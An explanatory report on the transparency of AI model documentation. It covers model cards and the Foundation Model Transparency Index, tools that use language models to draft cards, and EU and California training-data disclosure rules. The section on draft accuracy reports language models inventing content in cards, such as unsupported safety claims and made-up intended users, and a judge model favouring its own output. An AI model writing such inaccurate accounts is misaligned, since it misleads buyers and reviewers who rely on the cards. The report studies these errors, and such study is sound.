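The best-known measure of openness at these companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team led from Stanford University first published in 2023. A foundation model is a large model that others can build on. The index has 100 indicators, and a company gets one point for each one it discloses. They cover what went into the model (such as data, labour and computing power), the model itself (including its abilities and risks), and what happens after release (such as who uses it and with what effects). The information can come from any public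 document, not just a system card.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | First edition |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Same indicators, but companies supplied information themselves |
| December 2025 | 13 | About 40 | Revised indicators and a different group of companies |

In the 2025 edition IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies were least open about training data, the computing power used in training, and the use and effects of their models after release.

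Zhu describes the index as showing a decline after an early improvement. The average score did fall, but it doesn't measure how much more secretive the companies became, because it also depends on which indicators and companies are included. Suppose a company satisfies 60 of the 100 indicators one year, and the researchers then replace 30 of those 60 with more demanding ones. If the company satisfies only 10 of the replacements, its score falls to 40, even though it has not withdrawn any documents. Adding a secretive company to the list also lowers the average. In 2024, when the average rose, some companies disclosed new information specifically for the index. The public benefited, but the rise doesn't mean that the companies' model cards had improved. A fairer comparison would follow the same companies on indicators whose wording had not changed.

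*AI Transparency Atlas*, by Mamirov and colleagues, rates some companies much more favorably. Its language-model graders gave xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scores of about 80%, and a chart in the paper also shows Meta in this group. Most other companies scored below 60%.

xAI's results are the oddest, at about 80% on one scorecard and 14 out of 100 on the other within the same few weeks. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45 of their 100 points to safety tests and critical risks, which xAI's card for Grok 4.1 covers heavily. The training dataset and its processing carry only 13 points, so a company could say nothing about either and still score 87. The Stanford index asks much more about how a company built its model and what happened to it afterwards. The graders may also have been generous. According to Campsie and colleagues, the first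 Grok model with any extensive model card was Grok 4.6, which came out in August 2026, months after the Atlas gave xAI its high score.

The Atlas is more useful for finding topics that companies neglect. Documentation of deceptive behaviour is worth four points per model, and the 50 models together lost 148 of the 200 points available, or 74%. They lost 62% of the points for hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and 58% for child-safety tests. But these figures include many smaller developers. OpenAI and Anthropic now devote whole sections to deception, and the Astra card has separate tests for users under 18.

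### Models that arrive without a card

A model card published late is of little use to people who have already chosen the model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. The company said that the release was experimental and that it had tested the model for safety. But anyone could use the experimental version, and early users had less information about its risks than later ones.

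OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said it didn't need its own card because it was not a "frontier" model, or one of the most capable. This reasoning has some merit, since most of a system card concerns dangerous abilities, and a weaker model is unlikely to add new ones. But Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards to inform people who use a model, and a business building a product on GPT-4.1 would want to know where it fails even if a more capable model exists.

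Documentation was more punctual for the largest releases of autumn 2026. OpenAI published the Astra card on the day it released the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is dated September 1, and the models came out that week. Smaller models can still get less attention. OpenAI covered GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in an appendix added to the Astra card on September 22, and a week later it did the same for "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. Readers looking for the safety record of one of these products have to know to check the Astra card's appendices.

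## Why are fields left empty, and what gets them filled?

Authors leave fields empty mainly because filling them in takes time that nobody rewards, and because they often don't know the answers. Many have trouble imagining who will read the document, and some have commercial or legal reasons to withhold information. Language models can now draft most of a model card, but they do poorly on several of the fields people neglect, such as ethics.

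### Work that nobody rewards

Chang and Custis (2022), in *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, interviewed 24 people at large technology companies, AI platform companies and consulting firms. Some engineers said they would rather work on technical projects, because documentation had no effect on their performance reviews or chances of promotion. One interviewee, who led documentation work at a large company, said practitioners get little out of model cards themselves and, if the information is already in their heads, wonder "why do I have to take the time to write it?"

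Employers often took a similar view. A startup founder called documentation a "luxury", and another interviewee said that people won't pay for something with no direct value. Partnership on AI's *Current Challenges of Implementing Documentation* says that money, staff and agreement are especially hard to get when no auditor or customer requires the documents. Chang and Custis recruited people whose work already involved documentation, so reluctance is probably greater elsewhere.

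The interviewees did see benefits in good records, which helped new colleagues get started, saved teams from repeating mistakes and made errors easier to trace. But a team gets most of these benefits from describing how it built the model. A description of the people for whom the model fails mainly helps outsiders, which may be one reason training sections are so much more common than limitations sections.

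### Questions the author cannot answer

In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) asked 14 practitioners at one large technology company to answer the full list of datasheet questions for a dataset they had recently used. The participants had trouble with some questions and were unsure how much detail to give. When they didn't know an answer, they typically didn't ask anyone for help. Some who worked with data that arrives continuously weren't sure what counted as the dataset.

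The exercise was harder than necessary because the questions came in a plain Word document, without the usual guidance on when to answer each one. They also came after the dataset existed, which was later than Gebru and colleagues had intended.

Often another team has the information needed to fill in a field. Nahar, Zhou and colleagues (2022) found in *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* that documentation was among the main sources of trouble between the teams that build products with machine learning. According to *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023), practitioners have found the documentation of public datasets "never sufficient for model teams to understand the data". A developer who downloads such a dataset can't say who labelled it, so that information is also missing from the card of every model trained on the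 data.

Authors may also know a fact without seeing why it matters. A policy manager told Chang and Custis that teams struggled to understand why the questions in a model card were relevant to their work. Heger and colleagues' participants didn't connect the datasheet questions with possible harms, although the questions exist largely to prompt that connection. Someone might know, for example, that a medical dataset contains few patients over 80 and not mention it because nothing on the form explains what could go wrong.

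### No reader in sight

Participants in Heger and colleagues' study thought documentation was useful, but they struggled to work out what someone unfamiliar with their dataset would need to know. They thought more about whether colleagues had permission to use the data than about whether anyone should use it.

Many authors seem to write for people like themselves. Bhat and colleagues examined 132 model documents and found that 45 linked to an academic paper without summarising its key points. A link is enough for a fellow researcher, but a hospital manager choosing a model is unlikely to find the relevant paragraph in the paper.

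### Reasons to keep quiet

Chang and Custis found that companies were generally hesitant to disclose how their models work because they consider this proprietary. Secrecy is a good explanation for why some system cards have only one vague sentence on training data. It explains much less about the empty fields on Hugging Face, where most authors give their models away and many publish their training settings in full.

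There is less evidence on whether companies leave fields empty for fear of being sued, a risk that Gebru and colleagues raised. A plaintiff's lawyer could use a written admission that a model works poorly for older patients, but Lang Oreamuno and colleagues see a legal risk in saying nothing too. Companies will weigh these risks differently if the law penalises empty fields.

### Prompting authors while they work

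Bhat and colleagues examined whether promoting model cards had improved documentation. Their 132 documents covered 50 popular models on Hugging Face, 24 GitHub models whose developers had adopted model cards, 28 company models and, for comparison, 30 GitHub models whose documentation didn't mention model cards. They asked 22 yes-or-no questions about each document, such as whether it listed situations in which people should not use the model.

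Eighteen of the 22 topics appeared in fewer than half of the documents. Uses to avoid were covered in 32%, and bias or ethics in 35%. Fewer than 10% described how the developers had dealt with an ethical problem or gave measurements of one. Company cards and GitHub model cards were the most complete. The 50 Hugging Face cards contained about as much as the GitHub documents that didn't mention model cards, and only one of the 50 discussed ethics or bias.

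Bhat and colleagues concluded that Hugging Face's promotion of model cards had been ineffective. The better GitHub cards don't prove that the template works, because developers who choose to use it probably already care more about documentation. A template also does little if people only see it when they are ready to upload a finished model.

The researchers therefore built DocML, a tool that prompts authors during development. It works inside a computational notebook, a document in which data scientists write code, run it and keep notes. A panel beside the notebook shows the model card's headings. Pointing at a heading brings up a short description of what belongs there, and links lead to good examples. DocML warns the author about empty sections before exporting the card. It also connects sections of the card to the code they describe, so someone who changes the code can find the text to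 update.

Bhat and colleagues tested DocML on 16 people who had each shared at least one model before. After telling everyone about model cards, they randomly assigned eight to use DocML and eight to work in an ordinary notebook. Each participant received a notebook and an incomplete card that contradicted the notebook in three places. Participants had about 20 minutes to choose one of two models and complete its card, then another 20 to build a new model and update the documentation.

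| Result | With DocML | Without DocML |
|---|---|---|
| People who wrote about ethics | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| People who mostly kept the card and notebook consistent in the first task | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Planted contradictions corrected | 9 of 24 | 10 of 24 |

The result for ethics is encouraging but weak. Even if DocML had no effect, random assignment would have put all three of the 16 participants who wrote about ethics in the DocML group one time in ten. Because of a technical problem, one of the three got access to DocML only at the end of the second task. If we count that person as working without the tool, two of seven participants wrote about ethics with DocML and one of nine did without it.

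DocML made no difference to accuracy, and both groups missed more than half of the contradictions. Its clearest benefit was keeping the card and the notebook consistent. People without the tool tended to correct the card but leave the old text in the notebook, whereas DocML showed a single copy of the text in both places.

Two of the three participants who wrote about ethics noted that the model used data on race and ethnicity. The third described its sensitive data and its possible effects on two groups of people. DocML may have helped them write down what they could already see or work out, but measuring the effects on those groups would have taken a separate test. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory is a poor place to study such prompts because participants have just heard about model cards. Whether people would still read the prompts after six months of daily use is unknown.

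### How software drafts a card

Language models can write the text instead of prompting someone else to do it. Many older documentation tools work by reading a program's source code, but Lang Oreamuno and colleagues note that Hugging Face repositories mostly lack it and hold the finished model and its settings. Newer systems also read research papers. The process in *MetaGAI*, by Zhang and colleagues, has four main steps:

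1. Collect the research paper, the GitHub page and the Hugging Face page, and split them into overlapping passages of about 1,000 tokens.
2. Retrieve the passages relevant to each field. A language model rates every passage from 0 to 4 for how well it describes a field such as training data.
3. Draft an answer for each field. Three different language models do this separately, and each must supply a supporting quotation.
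4. Check the drafts against the original passages. A larger model removes claims that the sources don't support and combines useful details from different drafts.

One example is Bread, a model that brightens dark photographs. The paper described its three main components, the code on GitHub showed how many layers each had, and the Hugging Face page confirmed that all three sources were about the same model. In the robustness field, one draft compared Bread with competing models and another described what happened when the researchers removed parts of it. The checking model kept both.

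*AdaQE-CG*, from much of the same team, describes a system that searches more persistently. For each field, it runs a query, checks the answer for gaps and runs a more specific query, for up to ten rounds. If the field is still empty, the system looks at the cards of similar models. Zhang and colleagues do not let it copy details such as the developer's name, but they treat intended use and limitations as properties that similar models share.

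In their own sample card, the software filled in the licence this way, as "MIT". That may be correct, but another model's licence doesn't give anyone permission to use this one.

### How accurate are the drafts?

In *MetaGAI*, Zhang and colleagues gave ten language models only the research paper and compared the models' cards with reference cards produced by the four-step process. The best model filled in 79% of the fields that had content in the reference model cards and 70% of those in the reference dataset cards. On average, the ten models filled in more than 70% of the fields for explicit facts, such as model details, but less than 50% of those for ethical considerations.

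The reference cards are machine-drafted, so these percentages measure agreement with other software. Two doctoral students checked a sample of the reference cards and gave them average scores between 3.7 and 4.5 out of 5, so the cards are good but may contain errors. The three drafting models wrote very similar text on ethics, mainly because the sources contained so little about it that all three used much the same placeholder.

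The evaluation of *AdaQE-CG* shows how much scores depend on the judge. Two groups of students and two language models rated the system's cards and human-prepared cards on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Judge | Model cards by people | Model cards by software | Dataset cards by people | Dataset cards by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, group 1 | 3.98 | 3.74 | 3.59 | 3.34 |
| Students, group 2 | 3.50 | 3.32 | 3.70 | 2.74 |
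| GPT-5-nano | 4.29 | 4.33 | 4.31 | 4.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.33 | 4.46 | 4.31 | 4.48 |

Both groups of students rated the cards prepared by people higher, while both language models rated the software's cards higher. One of those models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had also written the software's cards, so it was rating its own output. The students' ratings are the better guide because cards are supposed to help people.

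Toma and colleagues measured invented content more directly. They asked a language model to rearrange the text of 48 long, popular Hugging Face cards under standard headings without adding anything. One of the researchers then compared the results with the originals by hand. Of the 1,440 subsections, 147 (10.2%) contained something the model had invented or misread.

The model invented details most often where the original card was likely to be vague. In 15 of the 48 cards, it made up or expanded the list of intended users, for example by adding "researchers, developers, businesses, and educators". It did equally badly on ethics, often copying the template's instructions into the card as if they were an answer. In the card for one DeepSeek model, it added broad claims about safety practices that the original didn't mention, which a buyer could easily believe.

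Toma and colleagues used a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write cards from scratch. A panel of language models that included Gemini 2.5 Pro itself judged 54% of these cards entirely correct, and nobody confirmed this by hand. The panel found errors in about 2% of subsections, which is suspiciously low compared with the 10.2% that a person found in the easier task, although the newer model may have made fewer errors.

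Most of the errors the panel did find were details that didn't match the cited source, such as the size of a dataset. Sometimes the sources conflicted. The card for Whisper, a speech recognition model, listed 80 sound-frequency channels, citing the research paper, but the model's settings file listed 128.

The fields the software left empty are just as informative. It had instructions to write "Insufficient information" when the files didn't contain an answer.

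| Subsection | Empty in the original cards | Empty in the generated cards |
|---|---|---|
| Caveats | 3 of 48 | 12 of 48 |
| Recommendations | 3 of 48 | 11 of 48 |
| Training datasets | 3 of 48 | 17 of 48 |
| Licence | 14 of 48 | 25 of 48 |
| Ethical considerations | 13 of 48 | 15 of 48 |
| How the makers prepared the training data | 20 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| How the makers prepared the test data | 36 of 48 | 20 of 48 |

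The software was good at finding technical details that the authors had not bothered to copy from their papers. It more often left caveats blank, probably because the authors had written what they knew about them only in their cards. When Toma and colleagues withheld the research papers for the 26 models that had them, the software left recommendations empty for 20. Generated cards for models without a paper would probably look more like these.

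### Who should fill in which field?

A person, a recording program and a language model are each suited to different fields.

| Field | Best way to fill it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Version, file size, training settings, energy use | Software records it | The computer already has the facts, and people forget them or copy them wrongly |
| Test scores | Software records them, and a person chooses the tests | Copying is easy to automate, but choosing only flattering tests can mislead readers |
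| Model design, data preparation | A language model drafts it from the paper, and a person checks it | The facts exist but are scattered through long documents |
| Licence | A person decides, and software copies the decision | Only the owner can grant permission |
| Consent, payment of workers, reasons for choosing the data | A person writes it at the time | Nobody may be able to reconstruct it later |
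| Intended use and uses to avoid | A person writes it | It depends on what the makers planned and are willing to support |
| Limitations | A person tests the model and explains the results, with software helping to collect them | Somebody has to find the weakness first |

Automatic recording is the most reliable method, but it covers the narrowest range of fields. It accounts for most of the environmental sections on Hugging Face. It also has to fit into tools people already use. Bhat and colleagues found only one GitHub project that used the Model Card Toolkit, a program released in 2020 that can put test results into a card. They suggest the toolkit offered little help with the sections on intentions and ethics, which authors still had to write themselves.

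Language models are well suited to filling in fields whose answers exist but are tedious to find. Checking a model's draft is quicker than writing one, but this only works if the person really checks. Toma and colleagues recommend concentrating the checks on the sections where models most often invent answers, which is sensible, but the person checking must know the right answer to recognise a false one. Someone who left the ethics section blank because the questions made no sense may accept whatever the model suggests.

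Limitations are the hardest field to fill in. Suppose a company builds a program that transcribes phone calls and tests it only on American speakers. Software that logs test results can report the error rate, say 6%. A language model can add that accuracy may be lower for other accents, because the cards of similar programs contain that warning. The warning is probably true, but a call centre in Glasgow still won't know whether to expect an error rate of 8% or 40%. The company's files don't contain that figure, because nobody has measured it.

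Working from those files, a language model could most usefully write that the company tested only American speakers, and list other accents that the company should test. An AI agent might run the tests if somebody supplied recordings of Scottish callers with correct transcripts, and the card could then include a real result. Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, which detects people and bags in images, has this kind of detail. Bhat and colleagues praise its warning that the model may fail on objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, on objects more than 20% hidden, and in dark lighting.

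## What happens when the law requires the document?

Companies publish legally required documents once they can be penalized for not doing so, but the documents can still be vague. The best evidence comes from the European Union's AI Act, which requires a public summary of the data used to train each general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks, such as a large language model). Most leading companies missed their deadlines by months and published their first summaries around the time fines became possible. Researchers in Dublin have since given nearly all of these companies' summaries a C or a D for usefulness.

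### The three parts of the EU template

Companies must write the summary on a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The Commission's aim, according to its *General FAQ*, is to make training data more transparent and help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights under EU law. The Commission received more than 430 responses to a consultation in 2024 and published the template on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began.

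The template is a six-page Word document. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, describe its three parts:

- General information covers the company, the models to which the summary applies, and the types and rough amounts of training data.
- The list of data sources has separate entries for public datasets, private datasets, web pages collected by software, data from users, synthetic data (material generated by AI) and anything else.
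- Data processing covers what the company did to respect copyright holders' restrictions on the use of their work, and to remove illegal content.

Companies report the amount of training data only in very broad bands. For text, they tick one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. Maynard notes in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Hugging Face's SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion parameters, are both in the top band. For most types of source, companies also disclose only whether they used that type, so a company that licensed one dataset gives the same answer as one that licensed nearly everything.

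The list of websites should be the most revealing entry. Companies that collect data online must name the sites from which they took the most, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. The requirement covers the top 10 percent of sites, though MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about its scope soon after the template came out. The list would probably include a national newspaper but not a novelist's small personal website, even if the company had copied every page of it.

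Open Future, a European policy group, had proposed a stricter template. Its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* says that the AI Office adopted the proposal's categories of data source but replaced its precise figures with broad ranges. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template a "common minimal baseline", and companies may add more.

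A company must publish its summary by the time the model goes on the EU market. According to Slaughter and May's *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training*, the summary must appear on the company's website and wherever else the company distributes the model. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market when the duty began.

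### A year without penalties

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin has tracked the summaries most closely. The August count below is from its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), and the December count is from *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website it keeps up to date.

| Date | Summaries found | Models judged to lack a required summary |
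|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2026 | 4, plus an unlabelled Microsoft document | |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 46 |

The four summaries in January came from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image company Bria AI, all much smaller than Google or OpenAI. Blankvoort and colleagues searched the web, model pages and companies' legal pages, but found nothing from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. That month, Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv that they were working to understand the requirements.

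*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reported in March that leading developers had still published no summaries. The same month, an AI Office official said that larger companies had been hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). Some developers had instead offered a passage about training data in a model card, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*.

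Summaries then began to appear. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated a day later, though the model had been available since December 2025. Both are marked as version 1. The timing is strong evidence that the prospect of fines led companies to publish when the legal duty alone had not.

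The later rise is harder to attribute to enforcement, because companies kept releasing models and the researchers kept searching. In August, 39 of the 59 models or model families on the lab's two lists had a summary (66%). By December, the number with a summary had risen to 80, but the lists had grown to 126, so the share was slightly lower, at 63%.

The 63% figure may be too high. Twelve of the 16 summaries still awaiting grades in December were Microsoft's, and some covered models such as Phi-1 and Phi-2, which came out in 2023 and did not need summaries until 2027. Microsoft deserves credit for publishing early, but these summaries raise the total without showing that companies met their current obligations. The list of missing summaries is also preliminary. It omits models from Alibaba and Moonshot, two major Chinese developers, although neither company is listed as having published a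 summary.

Some of the seemingly missing summaries may have an innocent explanation. Google accounts for 14 of the 46, and it sometimes publishes one document for a whole family of models, so a reader can't always tell which models a summary covers. IBM had the highest score on the voluntary transparency index in 2025, yet the lab found no summary for any of the four IBM models on its list. IBM may have disclosed much of the same information elsewhere, but that would not satisfy a law that requires it on the template.

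The count also depends on which summaries people manage to find. In mid-2026 Maynard knew of summaries for only 11 models and listed Anthropic, Mistral and xAI among the companies without one. By 7 August the Dublin researchers had found summaries from all three. The companies may have published some of these in between, but the researchers also say they found several companies' summaries by accident.

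### How the Dublin researchers grade a summary

Blankvoort and colleagues turned the template into 242 questions, each about one of six qualities. Four of the qualities, clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, count towards a transparency grade. The other two, accessibility and comprehension, count towards a separate usefulness grade, which measures whether someone could find the summary, understand it and act on it.

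Each answer scores 1 if it is sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if not. The researchers then multiply the score by a weight from 1 to 25, which the AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* sets according to how much the information matters. For example, naming the company has a weight of 5, while writing the date in the correct format has a weight of 1.

If a section has two questions, weighted 25 and 1, a company that answers only the first gets 25 points out of 26, or 96%, while one that answers only the second gets 4%. Under a simple completeness score, a company can earn as much credit for giving its name and address as for disclosing its data sources. Weighting the questions avoids this. The researchers combine the section scores and convert them into letter grades, with an A+ for 95% or more, a C starting at 50%, and an F for anything below 25%.

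A company could meet its legal duty and still lose points, because the researchers count optional questions as if they were compulsory, to reward companies that volunteer more. They chose the weights themselves and have not yet tested their questions with copyright holders or companies. One researcher scored each of the first five documents and another checked the scores. They recorded no disagreements, but that is less reassuring than agreement between two people who had scored the documents separately.

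The method also favours models with simple training data. It leaves questions that don't apply out of the score, and a clear "no" can earn full marks, so a company that uses every kind of source has many more chances to lose points. Apertus, a family of language models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored 100% for transparency in the sections on private, crawled, user and synthetic data. Bria 3.2 was trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires relatively little detail.

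On its *GPT-5.5* page, the AI Accountability Lab gives OpenAI's summary 87% for correctness, 58% for clarity and 45% for comprehension. The lab's researchers could not inspect the training data to check whether the summary was true. They assume an answer is correct unless the summary contradicts itself, so the correctness score measures only internal consistency.

### Mostly Cs and Ds

By early December the lab had graded 64 summaries. Of these, 11 got a B+ or better for usefulness, 26 got a C+ or C, and 27 got a D+ or worse. The table shows a selection.

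| Model | Company or project | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | B+ | A+ |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Firefly | Adobe | C+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
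| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Most projects at the top of the list already publish their data and methods. Apertus's makers filled in every field and marked the sections that did not apply, so readers don't have to guess whether a blank section was skipped or irrelevant. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend the completed document as an example, though they took off a few points for irrelevant material.

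The simple training data of some open models probably explains part of the gap between them and the large companies, but not all of it. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 follows the template's structure and lost points mainly because its answers were too general. Adobe and Bria, both commercial companies, got good grades for usefulness.

Enforcement has so far increased the number of summaries more than it has improved their quality. All six of OpenAI's graded summaries have the same two grades, from those it published in July to the one for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. Microsoft's summaries for newer coding models are better than its Phi-4 document, with a C+ for transparency and a C for usefulness. The Phi-4 grade is a little harsh, since that model came out in 2024 and Microsoft had until 2027 to publish anything.

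### How to fill in a field without answering it

The Dublin researchers' August review shows what a C can look like. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter out illegal content, so readers couldn't tell whether it had used them on the model in question. Anthropic wrote that "some data was collected up to" a particular date, which leaves open when it collected the rest. Both answers fill the field, and a keyword search would find the right topic in each.

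Many companies disclosed that they had used Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, but not which edition. The archive comes out in dated editions, and anyone can search one for a particular website. Without knowing the edition, a photographer can't check whether the archive held her portfolio when the company copied it. She learns only that the company used a very large collection of web pages.

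The template explicitly requires companies to name the websites they crawled, but none had done so by August. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly collecting its users' comments to train Claude, and the researchers found no information about crawled sites in Anthropic's summary. Fear of more lawsuits is a likelier explanation than ignorance, since a company that runs a crawler can record which sites it visits.

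Some companies, including Mistral, also left out the names of their crawlers. Website owners commonly block a crawler by listing its name in a file on their site. Without the name, they can't use this protection, which the law is supposed to support.

In its Phi-4 document, Microsoft gave a particularly poor answer to a yes-or-no question about its use of data. It wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", which is boilerplate that any company could use about any model.

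Summaries can also be hard to find and use, because there is no central register and each company chooses its own location and format. OpenAI linked its summaries from a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation. Maynard had to extract the SmolLM3 summary from the source code of an interactive web page. Blankvoort and colleagues found the same page hard to export, so they marked Hugging Face down for accessibility. They recommend that the AI Office host every summary on one site with a standard online form. That would be cheap, and it would make it easy to see which companies had not filed.

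The lab concludes that most companies are trying to tick boxes instead of complying. That conclusion is fair for the list of websites, which the law explicitly requires. It is less certain for wording such as "may use", which leaves readers unsure what was used but might come from standard text that a legal department wrote to cover several models at once.

### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, within weeks of gaining the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies before EU regulators, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

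More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. She did not name the developers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they had received a request.

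A company that ignores a formal request can expect another, and then a fine. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or order specific changes. It can restrict a model's access to the EU market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The office was still investigating compliance with the summary rule in early December, according to the AI Accountability Lab. It has opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers. Its first decisions will affect how good the summaries are as well as how many companies publish them, because companies don't yet know whether a C-grade summary is "sufficiently detailed" under the law. If the office accepts summaries that don't name the crawled websites, other companies will have little reason to name theirs.

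### California's law without a template

California took a lighter approach with AB 2013, a law on training data that took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites, though there is no standard form for it. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, counts twelve categories of information, including where the data came from, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned them.

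*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces how the law became weaker on its way through the legislature. The original bill required "a description" of the data, which became "a high-level summary" after opponents raised concerns about trade secrets. Developers may now give a general range instead of the number of data points. Later amendments limited the law to generative AI and to a system's original developer, and exempted some uses, such as operating aircraft.

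Companies complied quickly, at least formally. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all posted documents by the time Shen and colleagues wrote about the law early in 2026. None had published the EU summary by then, although that requirement was older. The most likely reason for the difference is that a few general paragraphs are easy to write and reveal little.

OpenAI posted a short statement listing public data, data from partners, material from users and trainers, and synthetic data. Google published a single statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. Its disclosure that datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright" would be true of almost any large collection of web text. Anthropic's document was the most detailed and tried to cover every category in the law.

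Even a mediocre EU summary is easier to compare than these statements. Maynard could compare companies' answers about user data and see that OpenAI and Meta had answered yes, while the makers of Apertus, Bielik and SmolLM3 had answered no. A template is therefore somewhat useful even when the answers lack detail, because readers can see which questions each company answered.

xAI challenged AB 2013 in court, arguing that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and compels it to speak, in breach of the US Constitution. It also complained that the law doesn't explain how the information would help consumers, so competitors would be the main beneficiaries. A federal court ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company is appealing. xAI has a point about consumers, although the statements from OpenAI and Google suggest that a company can comply without giving its rivals much of a roadmap.

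Orr raises a different objection, which also applies to the EU template. A list of sources shows what a developer used but not why, and the reasons affect whose writing ends up in the data. For example, crawlers follow rules about which pages to collect first, and these rules can favour older, well-linked sites in English. A company could name every website without disclosing those rules. Datasheets were meant to capture such reasons by prompting people to write them down as they worked, whereas both laws allow an account written afterwards.

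### Safety reports, clinical tools and government algorithms

Another California law, SB 53, covers catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a transparency report, which can be part of a system card. They must also send the state quarterly summaries of the risks from using models inside the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that the law doesn't specify what those summaries must contain. It suggests including details such as how long models work without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. It recommends sharing sensitive details only with regulators and trusted outsiders, so the public might still see only an outline.

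In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI denied this, saying that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. When a law holds companies to commitments they draft themselves, unclear wording can work in a company's favour, and the company can revise it.

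The United States has also required something like a model card in medicine. Under a federal rule that took effect in January 2025, makers of certified health-record software must give users up to 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, such as a program that predicts sepsis. These facts include the tool's intended use, its training data and how well it works for different groups. The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies, designed a model card in the style of a nutrition label that covers much of the same information. In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing the model card requirements as part of a wider cut in regulation. The coalition's card is voluntary, so hospitals could still ask for it when they buy a tool, even if the requirements are removed.

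Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for public bodies that use algorithms in decisions affecting the public. Each record describes what the tool does, why the organisation uses it and how humans oversee it. The government made the standard compulsory for central departments in early 2024, but through policy rather than law, and with no fine for ignoring it. By January 2025 only 33 records had been published, which a parliamentary committee criticised as too few. The slow start looks like the EU's first year, when there was also a duty but no penalty. Fear of copyright suits can't explain it, since the records mainly cover how a department uses a tool.

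### Three gaps between disclosure and its purpose

Shen and colleagues argue that laws on data transparency tend to fail in three ways. The required information may not serve the law's purpose, which they call the specification gap. Companies may not publish the information, or may publish it inaccurately, which is the enforcement gap. Even accurate information may not change anything, which is the impact gap. Their paper predates most of the EU summaries, so the summaries are a useful test of the argument.

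The easiest way to see the specification gap is to start with what a person wants to find out. Shen and colleagues do this by matching different goals with the least information needed to achieve them.

| Goal | Information needed | Do AB 2013 and the EU template require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid products trained on personal data | A statement on whether the developer used such data | Largely |
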